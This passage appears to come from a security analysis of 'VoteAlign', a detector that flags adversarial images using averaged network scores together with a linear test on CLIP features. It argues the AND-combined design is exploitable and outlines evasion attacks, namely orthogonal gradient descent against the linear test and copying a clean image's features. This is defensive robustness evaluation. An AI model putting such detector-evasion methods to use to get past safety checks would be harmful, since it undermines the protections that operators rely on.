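VoteAlign's method of avoiding false rejections may also make it easier to attack. It averages the scores of three small networks and rejects an image only if this average is above the threshold and a second, linear test on CLIP's internal features also flags the image. The linear test cut false rejections by 62% compared with the average alone and caused almost no additional misses on attacks that weren't designed to evade it. But an attacker needs to evade only one of the two tests. The linear one is an obvious target, because its score is a weighted sum of features whose gradients the attacker can already compute. Selective or orthogonal gradient descent could alternate between raising the score of a wrong class and pushing the linear test's score below zero. A second attack to try is copying the features of a clean image from another class, since all the scores depend on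 the same three layers.
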